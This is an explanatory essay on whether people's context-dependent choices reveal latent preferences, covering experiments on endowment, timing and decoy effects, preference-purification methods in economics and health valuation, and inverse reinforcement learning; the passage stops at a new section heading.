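# Inferring what people want from context-dependent choices: latent preferences or opportunities

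## How choices change with context, and why that matters

Acting on other people's behalf requires evidence of what is good for them, and economists have usually taken that evidence from what people choose. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a chocolate bar, economists infer that she prefers the apple, an inference they call revealed preference. They then count giving her an apple as doing her good, because they measure her welfare by how far she gets what she prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe this as the standard practice of neoclassical economics. This practice depends on the assumption that each person's preferences are stable and do not vary with context.

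Decades of experiments have put that assumption in doubt. People often choose differently from the same options when the situation changes, such as the order of dishes on a counter or the hour of the day. This is called context-dependent choice, and a feature that can alter behaviour without being part of the options is called a frame. It creates practical problems as well as theoretical ones. For example, a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever is in the most prominent place still has to put something there. She cannot decide which dish that should be by watching what customers take, because their choices depend on how she arranges the dishes.

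### The consistency that the inference needs

Suppose a person faces a set of options A and is free to take exactly one of them. The whole of A is her opportunity set, and C(A) stands for the option she takes. The weak axiom of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, expresses the consistency that the observer's inference needs. In words: if she takes x when y is available, she does not on another occasion take y when x is available. In symbols, leaving ties aside, for two different options x and y and any two sets A and B that both contain them,

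C(A) = x ⇒ C(B) ≠ y.

If B is the same set as A, the axiom requires her to choose the same thing each time. If B is A with something added, she may switch to the added option, but not from x to y. The axiom doesn't limit how odd her tastes can be, so a person who always takes a mouldy orange over a fresh one satisfies it.

The notation C(A) leaves out the frame. If C(A, f) is what she chooses from A under frame f, the problem is that C(A, f) = x, while C(A, g) = y under another frame g. An observer who applies revealed preference to both choices concludes that she prefers x to y and also y to x, so he has no consistent preference to satisfy.

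Context can affect a choice in several ways, four of which are useful to distinguish, though real cases often mix them. A choice depends on presentation when the way the options are displayed changes it. Li and Zhao (2023) point out in *Pacos*, a model of how online shoppers choose, that some shoppers always pick the seller at the top of the list while others favour the middle. A choice between x and y depends on the menu when it changes with the other options available. A choice depends on a reference point when people judge options as gains or losses from a starting position, often what they already own. It depends on time when it changes with the moment of choosing or with the delay before the consequences arrive.

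### Mugs: the reference point

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly split 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers each received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and marked whether they would rather have a mug or each of those amounts in cash. Buyers marked whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median value of the mug was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

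Sellers and choosers had the same options, since at every amount on the form they could leave with either the mug or the money. They differed only in that sellers already had the mug. Buyers, who had to spend their own money, valued the mug almost as choosers did, so most of the gap between buyers and sellers comes from reluctance to give up the mug rather than reluctance to spend. The researchers repeated the exercise with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, leaving the price tags on the mugs, and got values of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

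In four other experiments, Kahneman and colleagues tested whether sellers ask high prices out of habit. Students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum, then traded mugs, pens or folding binoculars under the same rules. Token trading reached 91% of the volume that theory predicted, while trading in goods reached 31% and did not increase as the markets went on. Bargaining habits should have reduced trading in both. The researchers favour loss aversion as the explanation, meaning the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They thought the gap reflected "a genuine effect of reference positions on preferences" rather than a mistake, and if that is right, there may be no error for an observer to correct.

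Each student gave only one valuation, so the experiment cannot show that any individual was inconsistent. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap of more than two to one would be very unlikely if each student had arrived with a fixed value for a mug.

### Snacks: the time of choosing and the delay

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack that would arrive in a week. The employees could choose fruit (apples or bananas) or something less healthy (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps or a salty nut snack). The researchers independently varied whether people chose just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and at which of those times the snack would arrive, making four groups of 50. These are the numbers who chose an unhealthy snack.

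| Snack arrives | Choice made after lunch | Choice made in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 13 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Late afternoon | 27 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

The difference between the rows is easy to defend, since a person who expects to be hungry next Tuesday afternoon has some reason to order a Mars bar for it. The difference between the columns is harder to defend because it comes from hunger at the moment of choosing, which will have passed long before the snack arrives. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to what the psychologist George Loewenstein calls an empathy gap, meaning that people find it hard to imagine a bodily state they are not in, so they judge by their present one instead.

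A week later the researchers came back and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked everyone what they wanted to eat right away. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy, while about five of the 101 who had ordered something unhealthy switched to fruit. Most of those who had ordered fruit switched even in the groups that were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions. The delay had changed for these groups but their hunger had not, so a failure to foresee hunger cannot fully explain the switching.

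A standard model of this pattern values a stream of benefits u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, running from the present onwards, as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ represents ordinary discounting over time, and β, a number below 1, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with β = ½ and δ = 1. A virtuous option yields 25 in its first period and 200 in its second, and a tempting one yields 100 in each. If consumption starts now, the virtuous option is worth 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 and the tempting one 100 + ½ × 100 = 150. If both are delayed by one period, the virtuous option is worth ½ × 225 = 112.5 and the tempting one ½ × 200 = 100. The same person will therefore plan to eat an apple but choose chocolate when the time comes, even though her β, δ and payoffs haven't changed. The formula predicts both choices but gives no grounds for calling either of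 them her real preference.

### Decoys: the rest of the menu

A traveller is choosing between two hotel rooms, one cheap and plain, the other expensive and handsome. The hotel then offers a third, which costs as much as the handsome room but looks slightly worse. Hardly anyone should want it, but in many experiments, adding such an option draws people towards the one it resembles. Researchers call this the decoy effect, or attraction effect. The added option is the decoy, the one it resembles is the target, and the remaining one is the competitor. If everyone had a fixed ranking, a new option could draw people away from the target but never towards it, so a genuine rise in the target's share means that somebody is violating the weak axiom.

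The size of the decoy effect depends heavily on how the options are presented. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered participants a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516, and 14% took the riskier gamble. Adding a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, doubled that share to 28%. With another pair of gambles, the share rose from 21% to 37%. When the experimenters showed the same probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the effect nearly vanished (24% to 26%, and 34% to 35%).

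They also ran 19 studies with things that people could taste, see or recognise, including fruit, soft drinks, popcorn and photographs of hotel rooms. The decoy did not reliably raise the target's share in any of them. The only change they mark as significant was a fall in the target brand's share, from 70% to 52%, when they added an unappealing third brand of bottled water.

One possible reason is that some of the comparisons behind the effect need numbers. Frederick and colleagues illustrate this with three cars: 25 miles per gallon for $25,000, 35 for $35,000 and 36 for $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like a bargain. People can't make that calculation when an option is a glass of diluted grape drink instead of a set of numbers.

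Other attempts at replication have had mixed results. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, produced the effect reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions weakened it. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found a robust effect in all their conditions, including graphical ones, though its strength varied with the order of the options and with whether they were shown as numbers or graphics. Their result makes it hard to argue that the effect exists only for numbers. It also means that how the menu affects choices depends partly on how the options are presented.

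Part of the disagreement is about which measure to use. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the attraction effect and two related effects. Added options robustly shifted the target's share relative to the competitor's, but the attraction effect raised the target's share of all choices only weakly. Only the second measure bears on consistency, because a decoy that merely takes customers from the competitor changes the ratio of target to competitor choices without changing anyone's ranking.

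The same caution applies to a test in which Li and Zhao asked 647 people to pick a seller of the same scale from each of two online markets. In one market, 45% chose one seller and 40% chose another. In the other market, where the competing sellers were different, the shares were 25% and 53%. This reversal is inconsistent with any model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen stays the same whatever else is on offer. By itself, it does not show that any individual shopper chose inconsistently. The competing sellers in the second market may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen the first seller, while those in the first market attracted people who would otherwise have chosen the second.

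The effect looks small outside the laboratory. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain, looking at pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other was of higher quality. When one of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on offer, preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%, and by much less among frequent wine buyers. These figures are estimates, because the researchers had to infer which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day.

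Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects and found that too few made participants bear the economic consequences of their choices. The attraction effect was still one of the two best supported. Decoys do seem to sway some people, sometimes a lot when the options are unfamiliar and numerical, and they seem to have less influence on shoppers who know what they like.

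### Allais: consistency under a stronger theory

The weak axiom is a modest requirement, and some famous inconsistencies do not violate it. For example, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. Under that theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Infante and colleagues use a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, which is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

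| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In the first situation people choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and in the second between Gambles 3 and 4. Many take Gamble 1, the certain half million, and then Gamble 4. Yet within each situation the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and on the first 11 tickets Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. With u for utility, choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 implies

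0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0),

and choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 implies the same line with the inequality reversed. No utility function can satisfy both.

The two situations have no gamble in common, so choosing differently in them can't violate the weak axiom. Calling the choices inconsistent requires a stronger theory, which a person could reject. She might reply that losing a fortune she could have had for certain is worse than losing one she was never likely to get. That makes her choices look dependent on a reference point, with the certain $500,000 in the same role as the mug.

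### When context is a reason, and when it only looks like a cause

Some changes in context affect what is in a person's interest. An umbrella is more useful in rain than in sunshine, so it is reasonable to take one on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones. The usual way to account for this is to describe the options more fully, so that "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in the sun" count as different options and the person's preference no longer appears to reverse. Hunger at the time of eating can be treated the same way.

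The repair needs a limit, however. If the observer may include every difference in the description of the options, then "a mug I already own" and "a mug I could be given" are different options too, and no pattern of choice will count as inconsistent. Somebody has to judge which features of a situation give the person a reason to choose differently, because this cannot be determined from the choices alone.

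Infante and colleagues think it would be very hard to defend doubling the value of a mug because someone has said it is already yours, or changing next week's snack because of the time of day you order it. But this only shows that something is wrong with each pair of choices, not which choice is mistaken. For the mug, $7.12 may be too high, $3.12 may be too low, or neither figure may be right. Similarly, if a worker orders an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five o'clock, that does not make the apple the correct order, even if a health-minded observer would prefer it. Expected utility theory does not settle the question for the Allais gambles either, since it permits Gambles 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 4 together, and does not rank one pattern above the other.

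Asking people how happy they are may not show what they want, because their answers also change with context. Infante and colleagues cite work by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman on the "focusing illusion", in which people judging their lives as a whole give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time.

In some retail energy markets, by contrast, an observer can identify a clear mistake. Competing suppliers sell identical electricity under different tariffs. Suppose one charges 20p a unit and another charges £150 a year plus 14p a unit. A household that uses 3,000 units a year would pay £600 to the first or £570 to the second. If it signs up with the first, an observer can reasonably say that it has made a mistake by its own standards. Infante and colleagues report that consumers facing complicated tariffs often fail to find the cheapest supplier. The observer can rank the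 tariffs by price for a given quantity of the same electricity, whatever the customer believes about them. No such ranking exists for a mug and $5, or for an apple and a Mars bar. Only the person's own ranking could show one of those choices to be a mistake, and that ranking is what the observer was trying to find out.

Economists and philosophers have answered this difficulty in two main ways. One is to keep preference satisfaction as the standard and look for a latent preference, a consistent ranking that a person is thought to hold beneath her inconsistent choices and would reveal if she were free of error. Finding it means deciding which influences on her choices were errors and working out what she would have chosen without them, a procedure known as preference purification. The other answer, developed mainly by the economist Robert Sugden, is to stop looking for her ranking and consider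 her opportunity set, the options open to her. On this view, if a student can keep or sell her mug, no one needs to determine whether it is really worth $7.12 or $3.12 to her. The standard is whether people have the options they might want to use, which Sugden's Opportunity Criterion defines precisely for a whole economy.

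## Reconstructing latent preferences by modelling the error

Economists who want to recover a person's latent preferences assume that she has them and that some process distorts how they show up in her choices. They model that process, find the ranking and the distortion that together best fit what she chose, and keep only the ranking. This is like subtracting two kilograms from the reading of a bathroom scale that you know reads two kilograms heavy. But you can check a scale with a known weight, and economists have no equally simple way to check their model of the distortion.

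### The cafeteria director and the error-free chooser

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, consider how the cafeteria director might order her dishes. She could put first the dishes she thinks would leave her customers best off, order the dishes at random, try to make customers as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Opponents of paternalism would favour the last option. But Sunstein and Thaler write that if the order strongly affects what customers take, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". Since nobody would advocate ordering dishes at random or to make customers obese, they conclude that the director should aim at what is best for her customers.

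Sunstein and Thaler call this libertarian paternalism, because the director steers people without taking any dish away. Their main practical example is retirement saving. When American employers enrolled workers in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out, enrolment rose dramatically. An employer has to set one default or the other, just as the director has to put something first.

The director still needs to know what "best off" means. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues take this list as an implicit definition of latent preference. On their reading, the director should work out what each customer would choose with all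 four, and treat that choice as the customer's own judgement of what is good for him.

Latent preferences are fairly easy to reconstruct when the person already has a goal. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) describes a man who would like to diet but orders high-calorie lunches without knowing how many calories they contain, and a woman who qualifies for a tax credit and has long been meaning to apply next month. An observer can use each person's goal to identify the mistake. He lacks information, and she seems to be procrastinating. A customer who takes cream cake because it is at the front of the counter may have no such goal.

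Infante and colleagues point out that the standard can guide the director only if latent preferences do not depend on context. If an attentive, well-informed and strong-willed customer would also take whichever dish came first, the standard would give the director no basis for ordering the dishes. Sunstein and Thaler assume that such a customer would not choose this way, but they don't defend the assumption.

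*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an exchange between Sunstein and Sugden about people who have no prior preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, a patient called Thomas cannot decide whether to have an operation. He will agree if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, or decline if she advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it, and he will be equally content either way. Sunstein concedes that Thomas's own judgement cannot settle which advice the doctor should give, though he thinks it still limits what she may do. Sunstein would choose the advice by looking directly at Thomas's welfare.

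Sugden replies that Thomas may not stay content. Shortly before the operation he might read a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round, and wish he had chosen differently. To decide between these two judgements, the doctor would need Thomas to have a preference that does not depend on how the facts are presented. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences, which he does not believe in.

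Sunstein (2020) gives latent preferences a smaller role. He proposes that regulators presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives when those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. But he would let regulators override even these choices if they make people's lives go badly enough, so he treats an error-free preference as strong evidence about welfare but not as the final test.

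### What an observer gains by recording the frame

The director still needs a way to infer a latent preference from sales figures. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) start from a function C(A, f), in which the choice depends on the frame f as well as the options A.

One of their examples concerns defaults. The chooser has a value u(x) for each option and an additional amount b(x) that counts only when x is the default. She keeps the default x if

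u(x) + b(x) ≥ u(a) for every other option a,

and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose that she values a basic pension plan at 5 and a generous one at 7, and that b is 3 for both. She keeps the basic plan if it is the default, since 8 is more than 7, and she keeps the generous plan if that is the default. If neither is, she takes the generous plan. An observer who fits this model and drops b will conclude that she prefers the generous plan.

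The same model would resolve the coffee mug puzzle by treating the choosers' $3.12 as the true value, since they had no mug to keep, and the extra $4 that sellers asked as b. This answer depends on the decision to treat b as a distortion. An economist who thought people have good reason to value what they already own would count b as part of the mug's value.

Recording the frame can change what the observer learns. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, one ordering determines which options a person notices first and another expresses her preferences. She considers only the first n options she notices and takes the one she likes best among them. Suppose a counter offers pie and soup, and she takes pie when she has time to consider only one dish but soup when she has time to consider both. An observer who knows n can conclude that she notices pie first but prefers soup.

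Without n, the observer sees only that she sometimes takes pie and sometimes soup. Salant and Rubinstein show that her choices then look like those of someone who ranks one dish above another only when it comes first in both orderings. Such a ranking does not distinguish what catches her eye from what she likes. They warn that a ranking can therefore fit every observed choice and still mix a person's preferences with the procedure she uses to choose.

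Even a complete record of frames may not be enough to recover someone's preferences. Suppose a customer walks along the counter and takes the first dish that is good enough, or the last dish if none is. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. By rearranging the dishes, the director can find out which ones are good enough, but not which of those the customer likes best, because he takes whichever comes first. Salant and Rubinstein note that a planner would want the better dishes earlier in the list, but in this case the planner would need some other way to find out which they are.

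Rubinstein and Salant (2012) state the general idea in *Welfare Preferences and Behavioural Data Sets*. They assume that the rankings a person displays in different frames all come from one underlying ranking. A distortion function D lists the rankings that a given underlying ranking could produce. The observer then looks for an underlying ranking that could have produced all the displayed rankings.

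For example, suppose that errors can swap neighbouring dishes but never put the worst of three above the best. On one day a customer ranks salad above soup above pie, and on another soup above pie above salad. The only pair he ranks the same way both times is soup over pie, so soup must be his best dish and pie his worst, with salad between them. He never displayed that ranking, and the observer can recover it only because she assumed his errors were limited in this way. Rubinstein and Salant allow for several conjectures about the distortion, and a different conjecture could lead to a different ranking.

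### Salience and mistaken beliefs

Other economists use a particular psychological theory to model the distortion. Infante and colleagues describe a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, in which shoppers give too much weight to whatever stands out. An option's price, for example, stands out when it is far from the average price of the options on offer.

| | Plain charger | Fast charger |
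|---|---|---|
| Worth to the customer | £12 | £15 |
| Price at a market stall | £2 | £4 |
| Price at an airport | £10 | £12 |

At the stall, each price is a third away from the £3 average, while each charger's quality is only about 11% from the average, so price stands out. If the customer then gives quality half its proper weight, the plain charger seems to offer 6 − 2 = 4 and the fast one 7.5 − 4 = 3.5, so she buys the plain one. At the airport, the prices are only 9% from their average, so quality stands out. If she gives price half its proper weight there, the plain charger seems to offer 12 − 5 = 7 and the fast one 15 − 6 = 9, so she buys the fast one.

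In this model, a rational consumer gives each attribute the same weight wherever she is. The fast charger is worth £3 more to this customer and costs £2 more in both places, so the economist concludes that she should have bought it at the stall too. With enough observations, he can recover the constant weights from her distorted choices. Whether these weights are her true valuations depends on whether she was wrong to be put off by a charger that cost twice as much as the one beside it.

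Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's method covers fewer kinds of error but has a firmer standard for identifying them. As Infante and colleagues explain, the economist first uses bets to find out what someone believes, assuming only that she prefers more money to less and a higher chance of a better prize to a lower one. Suppose she would rather win £10 if it rains on Saturday than have a 60% chance of winning £10 in a raffle. She must think rain is more than 60% likely. If it has rained on only 30% of comparable Saturdays, Kőszegi and Rabin would call the difference a revealed mistake in beliefs.

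The economist then works out what the buyer would have done with correct beliefs. Suppose she pays £50 for a policy that pays £100 if rain spoils her garden party, and that for sums of this size she wants as much money as possible on average. The policy is worth more than £60 by her own estimate of the chances, but only £30 by the historical frequency, so her purified preference is to keep the £50.

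Weather records, like electricity prices, do not depend on what she thinks, so they can show that she is wrong. But the method needs a fact that is independent of the person's opinion, and there was none for the students who valued the mugs.

### Correcting a patient's answer

Doctors and health officials sometimes have to act on preferences that people have expressed only in surveys. To compare treatments, health economists count quality-adjusted life years, which are the years a person spends in a state of health multiplied by a weight between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). One way to find the weight is the standard gamble, also called the probability equivalence method. A patient compares living in that state for certain with taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. She then says which p would make the two options equally good. Under expected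 utility theory, that p is the weight.

A second method gives the patient the gamble and asks which state of health, if certain, would be just as good. The two methods should agree, but they often don't. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, explains how to show the disagreement. The researcher takes the probability the patient gave for some state under the first method, puts it into a gamble, and asks her which certain state is equally good. She usually names a better state than the one she started with.

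Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, propose a correction. They model the patient's answers with a version of prospect theory, which adds loss aversion and a distorted response to probabilities to expected utility. They estimate the patient's utilities together with these two influences, then keep the utilities and remove the influences.

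Suppose that a patient is indifferent between a state of health for certain and a 0.9 chance of full health, with death as the alternative. Read at face value, the state is worth 0.90. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe how people treat the probability of a gain with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 0.61 is a typical value from choices between money gambles. If γ were 1, people would treat probabilities as they are. For p = 0.9, the top of the fraction is 0.9^0.61 = 0.938. The sum inside the brackets is 0.938 + 0.245 = 1.183, which becomes 1.318 when raised to the power 1/0.61. So w(0.9) = 0.938/1.318 = 0.71. The patient responds to a 90% chance as if it were about 71%, and an observer who corrects for this concludes that the state is worth about 0.71 to her.

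A treatment that restores someone from this state to full health for ten years produces 10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1 quality-adjusted life year at face value, and 10 × (1 − 0.71) = 2.9 after the correction. A public official who pays a fixed amount per quality-adjusted life year would therefore be willing to spend almost three times as much on the treatment after the correction.

This calculation treats every outcome as a gain compared with death. Bleichrodt and colleagues think that a patient who answers the standard gamble is more likely to take the certain state as her starting point. If u is the weight of that state, the treatment offers her a gain of 1 − u and threatens a loss of u. She is indifferent when

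w⁺(0.9) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(0.1) × u,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are her responses to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(0.9) / [w⁺(0.9) + λ w⁻(0.1)].

*QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) also uses this formula. Tversky and Kahneman's typical values are 2.25 for λ and 0.69 for the curvature parameter of w⁻, which makes w⁻(0.1) about 0.17. A single answer from a patient can therefore produce at least four different weights.

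| How the observer reads the answer | Weight of the state |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.90 |
| Distorted probabilities, certain state as starting point, no loss aversion | 0.81 |
| Distorted probabilities, everything a gain compared with death | 0.71 |
| Distorted probabilities and loss aversion, certain state as starting point | 0.65 |

The middle two rows differ only in where the observer thinks the patient starts from, and she may never have thought about it.

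Typical values for money gambles may also be wrong for a particular patient thinking about her health, so Lipman and colleagues measured the distortions separately for each of 99 students in Rotterdam. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. They answered standard gambles and also said how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health, a method known as the time trade-off. The two methods initially gave significantly different weights, but correcting for the distortions removed the differences for all three health states tested. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, published in 2026, similarly derives both utilities and a measure of loss aversion from people's responses to gambles.

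In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues also removed the discrepancy between their two methods. This is good evidence that loss aversion and distorted probabilities help explain why the methods disagree, but weaker evidence that the corrected weights are what patients really want, since two methods can agree on a wrong number. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no gold standard for utility". They recommend interviews in which patients reconsider their inconsistent answers, and offer the formula for when interviews are impossible.

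### Whose consistency the correction serves

Sugden distinguishes two ways of understanding the correction. In the first, which he calls debiasing, patients have true preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, and the formula retrieves them. He objects that the theory does not determine which of the many consistent rankings is a given patient's, just as it did not determine which pair of Allais gambles to choose.

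The choice of distortions also looks arbitrary if the aim is to retrieve something from the patient's mind. In Tversky and Kahneman's own theory, people also become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger. Bleichrodt and colleagues don't correct for this effect, so any caution it produces remains in their estimate of the patient's utilities. Sugden thinks Tversky and Kahneman would regard this effect as a bias too, in which case almost all of a person's caution about risk would count as error when the stakes are modest.

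On the other reading, regularisation, an official turns inconsistent answers into a consistent measure because he needs one for his own decisions. He chooses a theory that describes how patients answer, a theory of how public judgements ought to fit together, and a rule for converting the answers described by the first into judgements that fit the second. A patient can be happy to take each choice as it comes, but an official who spends other people's money owes them consistent reasons. He need not believe that a patient who violates expected utility has made a mistake.

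Sugden finds this second reading coherent and defensible, although he would rather judge policies by opportunity than by welfare. The correction is more modest on this reading, because 0.71 is a figure that an official has constructed from the patient's answers. The official can defend it in public and has to take responsibility for the judgements that went into it. Lipman and colleagues are similarly careful. They call departures from expected utility "bias" but decline to say whether loss aversion is irrational.

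### The same recipe in machine learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want a machine to serve people whose goals nobody has written down. They usually represent goals with a reward function, which gives each state or outcome a number for how much someone wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it.

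People don't always take the best available action, so the programmer needs a model of their errors. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe the standard one, the Boltzmann choice rule. If Q(a) is the total reward that a person can expect after taking action a, the probability that she takes it is

P(a) = exp(αQ(a)) / Σ exp(αQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to her and α measures how reliably she chooses. With α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. If two cafés are worth 2 and 1 to her, she goes to the better one 73% of the time when α = 1 and 99% of the time when α = 5.

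The machine then infers rewards from choices. Suppose α = 1 and somebody goes to a doughnut shop on two visits out of three and to a vegetarian café on the third. Ignoring the walk, the best-fitting rewards make doughnuts worth more by ln 2, or about 0.69. The rule allows for mistakes but assumes people make them at random, so they still choose better options more often. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine using the Boltzmann rule will predict her behaviour well and conclude that she wants to smoke.

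Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to give the machine a better model of the person choosing. They kept the Boltzmann rule for random slips and added two systematic sources of error. She can have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. She can also be inconsistent over time, because she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31.

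How she responds depends on whether she foresees this. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two characters who walk through a small grid of streets in search of lunch. Alice, who is naive about her future choices, sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would go into the doughnut shop on that route, so she takes a longer one and reaches the café. Alice's walk is not an efficient way to reach either place, so the Boltzmann rule alone could explain it only as a large random error.

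The program tests many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness. It calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to assign each a probability. Unless Alice's choices are very noisy, her walk implies that she values the café more than doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it. She can't value it very much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts. Beth's detour is more ambiguous, because if a noodle shop on her way turns out to be closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

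In one test, a character went to a doughnut chain twice and to the vegetarian café once, taking Beth's detour on the way. The program still assigned a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Without time inconsistency in the model, the program inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. The 120 participants who rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks knew that both characters were fully informed, and they gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and avoiding it. Other participants wrote their own explanations without knowing whether the characters were well informed. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's three most probable, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. For the three lunches, 54% of 50 participants thought the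 character preferred the café.

That last figure has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. It shows that many people do not simply equate what someone chooses most often with what she values most, but it does not show that they agree on what she wants. Because the characters were fictional, the participants' answers could show only whether the program reasons as people do, not whether it is right. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

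The model also includes a normative assumption. The program treats the character's rewards before discounting as her preferences, and the discounting as a bias. The inference that she prefers the café therefore depends on giving priority to what she wants when planning lunch over what she wants when standing outside the doughnut shop. An assistant that acted on this inference would steer her to the café.

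Other researchers later modelled further departures from ideal choice, such as limited planning and false beliefs about how the world works. Giles and Chan considered people who are still learning. In their simplest example, one button usually delivers an apple and another usually delivers a banana. If the buttons instead deliver fruit at random, an observer can't infer which fruit someone prefers from her presses once she has finished learning. But if she is still learning, gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples, even though she is wrong to think the button affected which fruit she got.

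An observer can draw that conclusion only if they know she is learning. Giles and Chan tested this with simulated people on a five-by-five grid, where the machine had to pick out the true reward function from 25 candidates, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 4%. When the machine mistook learners for settled choosers, or the reverse, it did barely better than a blind guess after 181 demonstrations. It was much more robust when it correctly assumed that the person was learning but got the details wrong. For one kind of learner, it still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% in most of the settings they tried.

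## Why choices alone cannot separate preference from error

Suppose one person gave both median answers in the mug experiment. She wants at least $7.12 to give up a mug she owns, but when she has no mug, she prefers any amount of cash above $3.12 to a mug. Perhaps the mug is worth $3.12 to her, and she gives anything she might lose 2.28 times its proper weight. Or perhaps it is worth $7.12, and she gives anything she might gain only 0.44 of its proper weight. Both explanations fit her answers equally well. But a friend who can give her either a mug or $5 should give her the cash if she overweights losses, and the mug if she underweights gains.

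Let v be what the mug is really worth to her, λ the weight she puts on losing things and g the weight she puts on gaining them. Her answers show that

λv = 7.12 and gv = 3.12.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so v could be any positive amount. If v is $5, she multiplies losses by 1.42 and gains by 0.62. Asking her the same two questions again would only measure 7.12 and 3.12 more precisely. Asking about pens and binoculars wouldn't help either, even if λ and g are the same for every good, because doubling every v while halving λ and g leaves all her answers unchanged. An observer can learn that λ is 2.28 times g, but not whether either of them equals 1.

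### Any behaviour fits any goal

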